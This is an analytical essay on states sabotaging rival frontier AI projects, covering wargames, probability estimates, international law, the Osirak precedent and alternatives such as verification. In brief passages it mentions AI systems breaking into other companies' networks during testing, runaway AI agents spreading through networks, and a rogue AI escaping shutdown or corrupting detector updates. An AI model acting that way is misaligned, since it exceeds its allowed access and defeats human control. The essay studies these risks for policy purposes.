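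In June the House Energy and Commerce Committee asked the FBI and White House advisers for a briefing on alleged foreign campaigns against American data centres. Its letter cited an estimate that opposition campaigns had delayed or obstructed about $45.8 billion of projects in Virginia alone. That figure covers opposition in general, so it doesn't measure the effect of foreign interference.

Domestic critics were already under suspicion before OpenAI and X published their findings. By early May, industry allies were criticising Senator Bernie Sanders for hosting a panel on the existential threat from AI with two Chinese scholars. The head of American Edge Project, which promotes the technology industry, wrote that Beijing was trying to "talk us into handcuffing ourselves." Jim Prosser, a communications consultant who once worked for Twitter, replied that a position shared by the Republican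 governor of Texas and the Democratic governor of New York was probably not a Chinese plot.

The accounts that X found may therefore have gained China little and given supporters of rapid AI development a reason to distrust people who wanted to slow it down. A discovered influence campaign could even speed up a rival's AI projects if it discredits the projects' domestic opponents. Innocent researchers could also be suspected of taking part in the campaign if they invite Chinese scientists to discuss the dangers of AI, although such contacts would be useful for negotiating limits that both countries could accept.

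## What exercises and expert estimates suggest

Neither nuclear history nor the war with Iran shows how leaders would decide whether to sabotage a rival's frontier AI project, so researchers have given officials and experts an invented crisis and recorded their recommendations. At least one analyst has estimated the probability of each step from fear to attack to surrender.

### China's crash programme and an American breakthrough

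In RAND's Day After AGI exercises, players act as senior officials advising the American president. Someone in the role of national security adviser leads the discussion, staff present options, and the group recommends what to do.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six runs of one scenario. In the first turn, American intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American AI company says it has crossed a performance threshold that it considers AGI, and asks for direct government support.

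The players had to judge whether to believe these claims. They wanted the government to be able to check such claims quickly and to work out whether reaching AGI first would bring a lasting advantage.

Many of the players' proposals would have sped up American AI. Players often recommended capital investment and looser energy regulation, and some suggested giving laboratories access to sensitive or even classified data. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about AI endangering humanity wanted to counter China's progress or accelerate America's. Players who put safety first would have given up some of the American lead in exchange for an understanding with China.

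Players who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage recommended a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. Players' views on that advantage also affected how seriously they considered options that might help American AI but make a crisis with China more dangerous.

This is consistent with Burdette and Demelash's argument that leaders are most likely to attack if they expect whoever gets AGI first to keep a lasting lead. But the exercise can't show that the belief causes the aggression. People who already favour a hard line on China may find it easy to believe that coming second would be a disaster. An aggressive response can also mean many things short of sabotage, so the finding is weak evidence of how many of these players would have attacked a Chinese data centre.

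The scenario also stops before the stage that matters most for a partial attempt. Neither turn includes an American operation that goes wrong or a Chinese one that is discovered.

### Who plays, and what they can choose

Girven, who works on the series at RAND, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios, totaling more than 1,400 player hours. Each run takes two hours, which implies about 13 players per run. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports 119 participants in ten runs of another scenario, about an AI-generated virus. If the six runs of Two Moonshots were of similar size, they involved roughly 70 to 80 people. Because people in the same room influence one another, their views are weaker evidence than the same number of independent opinions.

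RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI says it has now run hundreds of simulations. Running more of them makes it less likely that one forceful player accounts for a result, but it doesn't correct for anything that all the runs have in common.

Players in these exercises do not face the consequences of their advice, although some hold jobs in which they might have to advise on such a crisis. In May 2026, for example, Sunnylands, a retreat centre in California, hosted an exercise with RAND for senior officials from six federal agencies, congressional staff and leaders of AI laboratories (Sunnylands, 2026). A player can recommend an attack without suffering the retaliation, or patience without having to live under a rival's superintelligence. It is therefore hard to tell whether the games make people look more aggressive or more cautious than they would be in a real crisis.

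Two Moonshots also puts every player on the American side, so the exercise can suggest what might tempt American officials to act, but not how Chinese officials would respond to finding American malware in their data centres.

The designers of a game decide what the players know and which choices their staff offer them, and small changes can matter. War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, describes a simulated border crisis between two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue. Earlier studies of language models in simulated crises had led the designers to expect escalation, but the two sides avoided war. The designers then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the sides again avoided war. The players had set their own aims in these two runs, but for the third the designers told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms. Designers who keep adding pressure can learn what it takes to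 make a crisis escalate, but not how often a real government would face that much pressure.

Girven writes that the goal of RAND's series "is not prediction but preparedness." A small group may be enough for that purpose, since participants can discover in a single session that none of them knows who would check a company's claim to have built AGI.

### Games in which somebody attacks

Another RAND scenario starts with a cyberattack whose source the players don't know. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs. In the second turn, set about a week later, RAND tells the players that the attack was carried out by uncontrolled AI agents, which are now spreading through the world's networks with unknown motives.

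A government that had retaliated against a foreign rival during that first week would have hit the wrong party. Real sabotage could lead to the same mistake. A country whose AI project suffers an unexplained intrusion might blame a rival for what a runaway AI did, or blame an AI for what a rival did. OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed that their systems broke into other companies' networks during testing, so investigators would now have to consider both explanations.

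In some other games, players have attacked the hardware that AI depends on. In one, conventional missile strikes on data centres destroyed much of the world's computing power. The facilitators of another series concluded that disruptions to the chip supply chain slowed AI development but did not stop it, and that they made the situation less stable.

That conclusion closely matches what critics of partial sabotage predict. But in a game, the rules or the facilitators decide how much a lost chip factory slows anyone down, so the finding that AI progress continued may only reflect assumptions built into the game. The finding of instability is somewhat better evidence because it depends more on the players' choices.

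### A false report about a Chinese ship

A real incident in spring 2026 resembled the opening of one of these games. During the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated through the American military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The report was false, and an analyst had produced it with a chatbot, according to *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 2026).

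The analyst worked for a special operations command and had asked the chatbot to assess intelligence from the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and wrongly identified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to write up the result as a standard intelligence report. According to Geo News' *AI-generated false intelligence nearly triggered US operation against Chinese ship* (2026), armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were in the air when officials found the mistake. One of CNN's four sources said the incident "almost started a war."

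In *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, Biddle (2026) argues that the incident could have led to human extinction, and that the technology industry has ignored it while worrying about imaginary disasters. That seems too strong, because several further decisions would have had to go wrong between boarding a cargo ship and a nuclear war, and the remark about nearly starting a war comes from one anonymous person. Still, boarding the ship by force because of a mistake would have been a serious provocation.

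The players in Two Moonshots questioned the claims they received, partly because judging them was the point of the exercise. The military officers, by contrast, read about the ship during a war, in a report that followed the usual format. CNN's sources warned that pressure to produce intelligence faster could lead more analysts to accept an AI's conclusions without checking them properly, and said similar errors had occurred elsewhere in the intelligence agencies.

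A government judging a rival's AI progress would have the same reason to use AI, because it would have to piece together many indirect signs. Its mistakes would also be harder to discover. A boarding party can open a container and see what is inside, but an air strike on a data centre might destroy the evidence of what the computers had been doing, so the attacker might never learn that it was wrong.

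Officials barely caught the error over the ship. In Two Moonshots, the most aggressive proposals would have required the government to skip some of its normal procedures, which might leave even less time to notice a mistake.

### Delaney's odds

The exercises produce no probabilities, but Delaney gives some for the case in which the United States leads and China tries to stop it. He estimates that deterrence by sabotage has about a one in four chance of working, a figure that is the product of three judgements.

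He gives a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. He defines that loss as the Communist Party falling or China ceasing to be a great power. He expects Chinese awareness of AI to grow as its effects become more obvious, but thinks the Chinese establishment may struggle to take talk of a decisive advantage seriously. Chinese leaders might also share Fearon's doubts about a disarming strike.

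If China does have this fear, he gives a 60% chance that its attacks would delay American AI by at least six months. He thinks the strategic case for attacking is strong, but that China would find it psychologically and institutionally difficult to begin. Attacking would seem less outlandish if the two countries were already fighting over Taiwan. China might see no need to attack if it thought it could keep up by stealing American models.

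If the attacks do cause that delay, he gives another 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. He thinks the American public cares much less about dominating the world than about avoiding nuclear war. Washington could also avoid appearing to give in by saying it was slowing down because of its own safety concerns. But hawks might win the argument by calling any slowdown a surrender.

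Multiplying the three probabilities gives a 25.2% chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6) that China's attacks cause a serious delay and the United States backs down. The same figures imply a 16.8% chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that the attacks cause a serious delay and the United States does not back down. If China does cause the delay, there is therefore a 40% chance that the United States resists. It would then have a damaged AI programme and a grievance, and might retaliate or move its work to hardened or scattered sites and carry on.

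The remaining 58% consists of a 30% chance that China does not expect to lose its power and a 28% chance that it does expect to but doesn't cause a six-month delay. That 28% includes cases in which China never attacks and cases in which it attacks but largely fails. A botched operation that delayed an American company by three weeks would count the same as no operation. If, for illustration, China attacked and failed in a quarter of that 28%, and the United States carried on each time, the chance of an attack without the United States backing down would rise from about 17% to 24%, almost as high as the chance of the outcome Delaney counts as success.

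Delaney describes his 25% as the chance that these pressures slow AI development by at least six months. By his own definition, however, the attacks cause that delay at the second step, and the chance of getting that far is 0.7 × 0.6 = 42%. The 25% also requires the Americans to agree to slow down afterwards, so it is the right figure only for someone who thinks the delay is useless without that agreement.

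The results also depend on which judgement is wrong.

| Change to Delaney's figures | Serious delay, and the US backs down | Serious delay, but the US does not back down |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 17% |
| China expects to lose its power: 90%, not 70% | 32% | 22% |
| China's attacks cause the delay: 30%, not 60% | 13% | 8% |
| The US backs down: 30%, not 60% | 13% | 29% |

Halving either of the last two figures cuts the chance of success to 13%. But a confrontation becomes less likely if China is less willing or able to attack, and much more likely if the United States is more stubborn. People who agree that MAIM has a 13% chance of working could therefore still disagree widely about how dangerous it is.

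The figures would change together because, as Delaney notes, China would be less likely to attack if it expected the United States to escalate. If the chance that the United States backs down fell to 30%, and China, anticipating this, became only 40% likely to cause the delay, the chance of a delay without the United States backing down would be about 20%. That is lower than 29% but still above Delaney's own figure.

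Delaney's second step requires an actual attack, so the 25% also leaves out what would be MAIM's greatest success, a threat that works without one. He points out that the United States might choose not to race, at least openly, if it expected China to attack and expected to give way.

All three inputs are one analyst's judgement, and there is no record of similar crises to check them against. Delaney says others disagree with him on many particulars. If each input could be wrong by ten percentage points in either direction, the chance of a serious delay after which the United States backs down would range from 15% to 39%, and the chance of a serious delay after which it does not back down from 9% to 28%.

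## Law, consent and public reaction

Delaney's estimates cover the decisions of two governments, but other people also affect what happens after an attack. Allies can refuse the use of their bases, courts can order a company to stop, engineers can resign, and voters can change the government. An attacker that loses legitimacy therefore also loses practical help.

People can withdraw their support even after a success. American-led forces took Baghdad within three weeks in 2003, but nobody found the weapons stockpiles that had been the main justification for the war, and Spain withdrew its troops the next year, after a change of government. Companies can withdraw their support too. In 2018 Google decided not to renew a contract to help the Pentagon analyse drone footage, after thousands of its employees objected. A government that had partly destroyed a rival's AI project would probably need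 companies like Google to help it stay ahead of what was left.

Powerful states have often broken international law and kept their allies. But allied governments ask their lawyers whether they may help with an attack, and an ally that doubts the attack is wise can refuse on the grounds that it is illegal.

### When a state may use force

The United Nations Charter bans the threat or use of force against another state, with two main exceptions. The Security Council can authorise force to deal with a threat to peace, and a state can defend itself "if an armed attack occurs". The United States and China can each veto a Council resolution, so the Council will not authorise an attack on either country's data centres, which leaves self-defence as the main possible legal justification.

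Lawyers disagree about whether a state must be attacked before it can use force in self-defence. Some read the UN Charter literally and think it must. Many others accept anticipatory self-defence against an imminent attack. They usually cite the *Caroline*, an American steamer that British forces destroyed in 1837 because it was supplying rebels in Canada. The American secretary of state, Daniel Webster, wrote that Britain had to show a need that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation." A government that had spent months watching a rival's training runs and choosing between cyberweapons would struggle to meet this test.

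The American and British governments use a looser test, developed largely for terrorism, that also considers how likely and serious the attack would be and whether there will be another chance to stop it. This would help a government that wanted to stop an intelligence recursion, because its chance to act might last only a few weeks. However, the government would still have to expect an attack. The reason for most maiming attacks is that a rival is growing stronger, and few governments accept that this alone entitles a state to use force.

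The Charter's ban on threats of force is also a problem for MAIM, which relies on such threats. The International Court of Justice advised in 1996 that if a use of force would be illegal, a declared readiness to use it is illegal too. A government could therefore break the Charter just by threatening to bomb any data centre running a recursion. States often go unpunished for such threats, but this one would give the target grounds for a legal complaint before any attack.

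### Sabotage that breaks nothing

Governments that have published their views on cyberattacks generally judge them by their scale and effects. Malware that made a cooling system fail and burned down a data centre would probably be a use of force, as a bomb with the same result would be. Stuxnet also caused physical damage, but the *Tallinn Manual* (2013), an influential but unofficial guide to cyber law, records disagreement among its experts about whether it amounted to an armed attack.

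The law is much less settled if a saboteur corrupts a model but leaves the machines intact. France considers that a cyber operation can be a use of force even if it has no physical effects, and the Netherlands does not rule this out when the economic damage is very serious. An operation that is not a use of force might still violate the target country's sovereignty, but Britain denies that sovereignty is a separate rule that a cyberattack can break.

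Sabotage might also be unlawful intervention, which means coercing a state over something it is entitled to decide for itself. If nobody notices that sabotage has spoiled a training run, it is debatable whether the saboteur has coerced anyone. An attack intended to make a government abandon its project looks much more like coercion. The openness that lets a limited attack work as a warning may therefore weaken the attacker's legal position.

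The victim's options depend on the same distinctions. In 1986 the International Court of Justice held that only the gravest uses of force count as armed attacks, which permit self-defense. The United States, however, claims a right to defend itself against any unlawful use of force. A state that suffers less serious sabotage can take countermeasures, such as a proportionate cyber operation, to make the responsible state stop, but it cannot lawfully respond with missiles.

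A cyberattack that defenders catch early could leave the attacker in a better legal position than one that succeeds and wrecks a building. An attacker whose missile strike fails gains no such advantage, because firing a missile at another country is a use of force even if it hits an empty field.

On 27 August 2026, China's foreign ministry spokesman, Lin Jian, accused the United States of hacking China's national time service and preparing access for later large-scale sabotage, according to Legal Daily's *外交部：强烈不满美方再次借网络安全问题向中方泼脏水* (2026). He was responding to an American accusation that Chinese hackers had targeted the Justice Department, NASA and the Senate, among others. Lin called for dialogue and did not threaten retaliation, but his accusation suggests that the preparations Hendrycks and Khoja describe as routine work for cyber units can do diplomatic harm before anyone uses them.

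A government that sabotages a rival's AI project for fear that the rival will lose control of it could also plead necessity. International law sometimes excuses a state for breaking an obligation if that was the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent danger. No court has applied this plea to AI. It might cover secretly corrupting a training run, but it cannot excuse aggression, such as an air strike on the data center.

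### Why a company has no such defence

The UN Charter's right of self-defence belongs to states. A laboratory that carried out a pivotal act on its own would be committing ordinary crimes, such as hacking and destroying property, in every country where it attacked. American law does not let a company break into someone else's computers, even to stop an attack on its own systems. Launching a military expedition from American soil against a country at peace with the United States is also a crime.

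The laboratory's leaders could plead necessity, the criminal-law defense that they broke the law to prevent a greater harm. Courts usually require an immediate danger and no lawful alternative. Leaders who had planned the act for years would have to explain why they had not taken their evidence to the authorities.

If a pivotal act only half succeeded, many courts would still be able to try the people responsible, whereas after a complete success there might be none. Agreeing to commit a crime can itself be a crime, so employees might risk prosecution long before the laboratory was able to act. That would give them another reason to keep secrets from one another, besides the distrust that Critch predicted.

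The laboratory's home government would also face legal and diplomatic trouble. A state is responsible for what a company does on its orders, and it must not knowingly let anyone use its territory to harm other states. If a laboratory in California wrecked Chinese data centres, China's leaders would be unlikely to believe that Washington had not known. The American government might best persuade them by seizing the laboratory and arresting its leaders.

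### The condemnation of the Osirak raid

On 19 June 1981, twelve days after Israel bombed Osirak, the Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 487. Israel had claimed self-defence, but the Council strongly condemned the raid as a clear violation of the Charter, told Israel to refrain from such acts or threats in future, and said that Iraq was entitled to redress. It also affirmed Iraq's right to develop peaceful nuclear technology and called on Israel to open its own nuclear sites to inspection.

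The United States voted for the resolution, but only after negotiators had kept sanctions out of it. The United States also delayed deliveries of F-16 fighters to Israel for about two months. Israel suffered a diplomatic defeat but faced little lasting punishment.

American officials viewed the Osirak raid much more favourably after the 1991 Gulf War, in which the United States fought an Iraq without nuclear weapons. Dick Cheney, the defence secretary, gave the man who had commanded Israel's air force in 1981 a satellite photograph of the ruined reactor, with a note thanking him for making the war easier. When Israel bombed Syria's reactor in 2007, the Council passed no comparable resolution, though Israel's silence and Syria's secrecy also help explain this. Historians have since shown how the Osirak raid spurred Iraq's secret programme, which makes the raid look less successful. Resolution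 487 still stands, and many international lawyers still think the raid was illegal.

Opinion in Washington about Israel's 1981 raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor changed because Saddam Hussein invaded Kuwait nine years later. Someone who had partly disabled a rival's AI project could hope for similar vindication, but would need help within weeks, while the rival was rebuilding.

The Council also objected that Israel had bombed a site under international inspection, and called the attack a serious threat to the whole inspection system. The same objection would apply to an attack on an inspected data centre. MAIM's supporters hope to move from sabotage to inspections, but few governments would admit inspectors if doing so offered no protection from attack.

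### Can seeking superintelligence be an act of war?

Hendrycks and Khoja would reject the comparison with an aggressor. They argue that sole control of artificial superintelligence (ASI) could undo nuclear deterrence, and they write that "Pursuing ASI dominance can be considered an act of war". They therefore argue that threatening to sabotage a bid for such control can be a proportionate act of self-defence.

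Present law does not support the claim that training an AI model is an act of war. That term is old, and the test under the UN Charter is whether there has been an armed attack. The General Assembly's 1974 definition of aggression gives examples such as invasion, bombardment and blockade, which all involve armed force, while training a model does not. The International Court of Justice held in 1986 that a state's level of armament is limited only by rules the state has accepted. If a state may lawfully build missiles that could destroy its rival, it is hard to see why building a data centre would be an attack.

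Anticipatory self-defence would require evidence that the rival meant to attack once its system was ready. The rival's capability might not even be decisive. According to *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, AGI would not automatically give its owner geopolitical dominance. The owner would have to find valuable tasks that AGI could do more cheaply than the alternatives, and might not always succeed. This objection is stronger against attacking a project to build human-level AI than against attacking one on the verge of superintelligence, which is the case Hendrycks and Khoja have in mind.

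Hendrycks and Khoja's claim that a bid for dominance is an act of war would also apply to American companies. They quote Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as writing that a temporary lead "could be parlayed into a durable advantage." On that reasoning, a Chinese lawyer could cite his sentence to justify sabotaging Anthropic now. Hendrycks and Khoja might accept this, since they expect every power to resist a rival's bid. But each government would then decide for itself when another country's research had become an attack, which the UN Charter was meant to prevent.

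The claim is more plausible as a proposal for changing the law. Hendrycks and Khoja expect norms to shift as the stakes become clear, and think states will then have little difficulty justifying sabotage to audiences at home and abroad. Norms about nuclear weapons changed without creating a general right to bomb suspected nuclear programmes. Most states have promised by treaty not to build the weapons, and in 1992 the Security Council called the spread of weapons of mass destruction a threat to peace.

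### The reaction to Jacob Stokes

An episode in September 2026 gives some idea of how far opinion has moved. Jacob Stokes, who wrote *Superpowers and AGI*, is deputy director of CNAS's Indo-Pacific programme and worked on national security in the Obama administration. *Superpowers and AGI* examines how competition between the United States and China would change if AGI were imminent or already existed, without predicting whether it will arrive.

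The report recommends a scenario exercise on when and how Washington might step in to prevent a Chinese AGI. It also recommends preparing to copy or steal the technology if China gets it first, and holding diplomatic talks with China about AGI. It does not recommend a strike. CNAS adds that China's AI community, unlike Silicon Valley, does not yet have AGI as its guiding aim and might never.

Elsewhere in the report, Stokes discusses more forceful options, including sabotage by infiltrators or hackers and bombing the data centres that train and run a Chinese AGI, possibly before it is finished. He suggests that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation" (quoted in Wilkins, 2026, *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*), but warns that bombing would be the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war (quoted in *Un ancien responsable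 de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, Developpez.com).

At an online event on 3 September, Stokes went further than the published recommendation. According to the South China Morning Post, he said that the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and other agencies should start assessing what intelligence they would need to justify such measures. This is not a call to attack, but working out what evidence would justify a strike is a practical step towards being able to order one, whereas an exercise can remain hypothetical.

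Later accounts left out much of this. Guancha, a Chinese news site, reported in the headline of *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议袭击中国数据中心* (2026) that an American think tank had proposed attacking Chinese data centres. Wilkins described the idea as bombing them "to smithereens" and wrote that the report assumes AGI is inevitable.

The angriest response came from Hu Xijin, a former editor of the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. As 愛傳媒's *美智庫竟把「轟炸中國AI資料中心」列入選項 胡錫進警告：真打就反擊美本土* (2026) reports from Taiwan, Hu wrote that China should treat a strike as a declaration of war and retaliate against American bases and data centres in the Asia-Pacific, and against the United States itself. He also urged China to keep strengthening its nuclear arsenal. He said he did not want a war and that only the prospect of very severe consequences would deter an attack.

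Guancha acknowledged that a think tank's report is not government policy, but argued that discussing strikes so openly poisons the atmosphere and that technological competition is no reason to declare war. In Kankanews's *人工智能专家：妄言攻击中国数据中心因为美国急了* (2026), Peng Jiahao, a researcher at the Shanghai AI research institute, objected to comparing AGI with nuclear weapons. He described AGI as a foundation for almost all future technology, like the internet, and asked whether anyone would call the internet a weapon.

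William Hartung of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group in Washington, called it extremely reckless to strike data centres on the basis of how China might or might not use them in future, and warned of a war between two nuclear powers.

These were the views of commentators, and Hu is a poor guide to what Chinese leaders would do. Still, his threat of retaliation on the territory of America's allies would give those allies a strong reason to keep their bases out of any attack. Peng's comparison also suggests that, after a strike, the Chinese government could present itself as the victim of an attack on ordinary industry. Hendrycks and Khoja can take some encouragement from a former official at a mainstream think tank discussing the bombing of data centres at all, but less from the public reaction.

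The timing was bad for diplomacy. 愛傳媒, citing Reuters, noted that the US and China were preparing to hold their first formal talks on AI safety in mid-September, before a meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping. A think tank's recommendation caused this much anger, so discovering a government plan would presumably have made the talks much harder.

### Strikes under a treaty

Yudkowsky wrote in his 2023 article for Time, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, that states enforcing a worldwide moratorium should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by air strike, and should fear a war less than a violation of the moratorium. He has since stressed that he meant predictable enforcement by states and that he opposes violence by individuals. MIRI's 2025 draft treaty would allow such strikes as a last resort.

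Barnett and Scher list international legitimacy among the main advantages of an agreed halt, and breaking international norms among the drawbacks of an American national project that seeks to control AI worldwide. Both judgements are plausible, but how much legitimacy a treaty provides depends on whether the target has signed it.

A state can consent to foreign military action on its own territory. The African Union's founding treaty goes further by giving the Union a right to intervene in member states in cases of genocide, war crimes or crimes against humanity. Lawyers dispute whether a government can consent so far in advance, especially if it withdraws its consent before the intervention begins. The UN Charter also overrides any treaty that conflicts with it.

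A state that uses force under a treaty may still face international opposition. After a coup in Cyprus in 1974, Turkey invaded, citing a 1960 treaty that let it "take action" to restore the island's constitutional order. The Security Council still demanded an end to foreign military intervention. A treaty on superintelligence would need to define much more precisely what force it allowed and who could order it.

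A treaty cannot bind a country that has not joined. In Time, Yudkowsky described such a country building a forbidden cluster of chips, and bombing the cluster would raise the same legal problem as a unilateral attack. But if the United States and China had both joined, neither would have much reason to veto action against a smaller country that refused. The Security Council could then authorise a strike if Russia, Britain and France did not block it. Attacks under MAIM could not get this authorisation, because their main targets hold vetoes.

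A treaty would also help if a strike only partly succeeded. The members would already have agreed on what was forbidden, so they could stop selling chips to the target and demand inspections without first arguing about whether its project was dangerous. However, if they had bombed a harmless data centre because of faulty intelligence, they would share the blame, and some might leave the treaty. A nuclear-armed member that had broken the treaty could still retaliate.

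## Alternatives judged by how they fail

Several researchers have proposed ways to get through the transition to superintelligence without relying on one decisive move. They mostly describe what would happen if their proposals worked. But governments rarely finish large programmes on time or keep every promise, so it also matters what would be left if a proposal only half worked.

### Riding out a rival's breakthrough

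Frelinger and Mueller's AGI Rideout strategy puts resilience and defence ahead of racing or restraint. It borrows from the developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. It aims to avoid disaster whatever course AGI takes, and to leave later leaders as many options as possible.

Mueller's chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues considers deterrence by denial, deterrence by punishment, and offering a rival something that makes peace more attractive. Resilience is mainly a form of denial. It has an advantage over punishment when sabotage is covert, because a backup data centre is useful even if nobody knows who attacked the original.

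If a government planned backups for ten important sites and completed only five, an attack would probably still do less damage than if it had built none. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, suggests that even modest advantages in resilience could compound into a decisive competitive edge. But the benefit might be smaller than the number of backups implies, because backups can share a weakness that an attacker could look for. For example, five extra data centres might all depend on the same supplier of electrical transformers.

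The main danger of stopping halfway is that a rival may attack before the work is complete. *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), an anonymous critique of the strategy, warns that China might also take the construction for preparations to seize a lead.

One objection in the same critique is that a rapidly self-improving AI could put its owner ahead faster than anyone else could adapt, so riding out the transition would only postpone defeat. Fearon's work suggests a partial answer for countries with nuclear weapons. North Korea's economy is tiny beside America's, yet its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion. Fearon compares a conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war, whereas older wars were more like wrestling matches that the stronger side could expect to win. A country that fell far behind in AI might therefore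 keep its independence, but North Korea's example gives little reason to hope that it would keep much else.

Nuclear weapons would not deter an AI that nobody controlled. Resilience could even make that problem worse, because dispersed data centres with good backup power are harder for their own government to shut down.

### Promising not to attack

Mazarr's proposal in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* also centres on resilience, but adds diplomacy. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. They could then cooperate against dangers that both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. The United States would also learn as much as possible about foreign AI programmes and keep investing to avoid falling decisively behind. Mazarr calls the result a "Resilient Equilibrium".

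If the promises lapsed, the resilience would remain, along with whatever the two governments had learned from working together. Having the promises without the resilience would be riskier, because a rival can break a promise faster than a country can disperse its data centres.

The parts of the programme also conflict with one another. Learning as much as possible about Chinese AI would involve spying, and access that lets a spy read a laboratory's files might let a saboteur change them. If China found American malware that had only been collecting information, it could reasonably suspect that the promise was false. It might then trust the United States less than if the United States had never made the promise. Heavy American investment in AI could similarly look like racing.

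The plan relies on Mazarr's expectation that advanced AI will arrive gradually. He concedes that leaders might lose patience if a single profound threshold made one side face possible strategic defeat. A government that had kept its promise would then have given up preparations it now wanted.

He would reply that it had given up little by making the promise, because attacks on a large country's AI industry are impractical anyway. That is a good argument about missile strikes on hundreds of targets, but a weaker one about covert sabotage, which might well delay a project by some months and which the promise would presumably also rule out.

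### Sharing the work

In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch's example of shared work combines a more secure internet with devices that use electromagnetic pulses to disable hardware running rogue AI. He expects changing the world piece by piece in this way to cause less alarm than one laboratory's plan to make all the changes itself.

In this example, if companies secured only half of the world's computers, the owners of those computers would still be better off. But a rogue AI could escape shutdown devices that covered only half of the world by moving to the other half.

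Commenters on Critch's essay also doubted that anyone could build a reliable detector for rogue AI. An inaccurate detector would either shut down harmless computers or miss dangerous ones, depending on how readily it acted. An accurate detector would have to recognise AIs that did not exist when its makers designed it. If engineers regularly updated it to recognise new AIs, a capable AI could try to corrupt the updates.

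One commenter, who had worked on secure hardware, suggested having people review each alarm and asked what an American system would do about a suspected rogue AI in China or Russia. If a false alarm led the system to fire a pulse at a foreign data centre, the victim would have much the same grievance as the victim of a maiming attack. A cooperative process can therefore provoke retaliation too, unless the countries concerned have agreed to let the system act on their territory.

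In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose that a cartel of leading states and companies adopt common standards, such as distinct hardware or verifiable watermarks, that make military AI recognisable. They think AI falls into a "dead zone" for arms control, because its civilian and military uses are so closely mixed that checking one would expose secrets about the other. Companies would have commercial reasons to join, including higher prices from governments and access to markets that might otherwise exclude them. If only half of the leading companies joined, governments could still recognise those companies' military systems. But the scheme would not stop a member from building superintelligence and calling it civilian.

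This illustrates a broader complaint about pivotal processes. As one of Critch's commenters pointed out, it is clear how a world would be safe from rival AGI if no rival had the hardware to build it. But nobody has described, in comparable detail, a process that ends in an equally safe world. Bensinger also worried that if a plan had many steps and participants, its flaws would be harder to spot and more could go wrong.

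How much this matters depends on whether each contribution is useful by itself. Suppose ten institutions each have a 90% chance of doing their part. On average nine will do it, which is a good result if each part helps separately. But if the plan needs all ten, it is still all-or-nothing even though the work is shared, and it succeeds only 35% of the time if their chances are independent.

### Verified limits

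In 1963 the Soviet Union offered to allow three on-site inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests, but the United States wanted seven. Inspections would help because instruments could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but inspectors could also spy. The two sides disagreed about other things as well and never agreed on a complete ban. The treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests. Daley (2026) uses this episode in the War on the Rocks article *Proving the Negative* to introduce the difficulties of verifying limits on AI.

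Daley imagines an agreement that requires the United States and China to declare in advance any training run that uses more than a set amount of computing. It would not cap what AI could do. Laboratories and cloud companies would keep records that are hard to falsify. A jointly governed technical body would compare the records with counts of chips and request access if something looked wrong. Other countries that host chips would have to help.

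Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues want much stronger limits. In *AI 2040* (AI Futures Project, 2026), they recommend that the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence to 2040, a decade later than the researchers would otherwise expect it. In their scenario, all AI research becomes public, dozens of companies catch up with the leaders, and countries deliberately enter a state of "mutually assured compute destruction". The name suggests that this plan, too, ultimately depends on a threat.

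Imperfect monitoring can still discourage cheating. If inspectors had a 50% chance of catching each secret training run, a cheater that needed three runs would escape detection only one time in eight. That assumes the chances are independent, which they would not be if the cheater used the same good hiding place every time.

Nuclear history gives some reason to value incomplete agreements. The 1963 treaty ended American, Soviet and British tests in the atmosphere, although all three countries kept testing underground. A complete ban followed in 1996 and has never entered into force, but the monitoring network built for it has detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests. Daley notes that a group of scientists spent two decades developing and testing ideas for the network before governments agreed on the ban. AI negotiators probably don't have two decades, so he suggests starting joint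 tests now and revising them in short cycles.

A limit that covers only part of the problem can also give false comfort. A country could respect the limit and still surprise its rival, because better algorithms let developers get more from the same amount of computing, and a model can gain abilities by reasoning for longer, without a new training run. Inspectors can also be too late to prevent anything if they discover a secret run after its owner has copied the finished model.

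If the agreement broke down, each side might also know more about how to attack the other. Inspectors checking a training run might need to learn how many chips a site has, how they are connected and where the bottlenecks are, and the same information would help a saboteur. Daley proposes what he calls filterability, which means the system should separate proof of compliance from everything else and let the inspected country check what inspectors collected. He admits that nobody knows whether this can work against a hostile state.

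He also describes a vicious circle. A government that fears spying restricts what inspectors can see, which leaves more doubt about whether it is cheating. Opponents of the agreement in the other country use that doubt to demand stricter checks, which make the first government more afraid of spying. Better AI can speed this up because it helps inspectors both detect cheating and work out secrets from apparently harmless data. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) identifies a similar trade-off between transparency and security but argues that verification may be workable.

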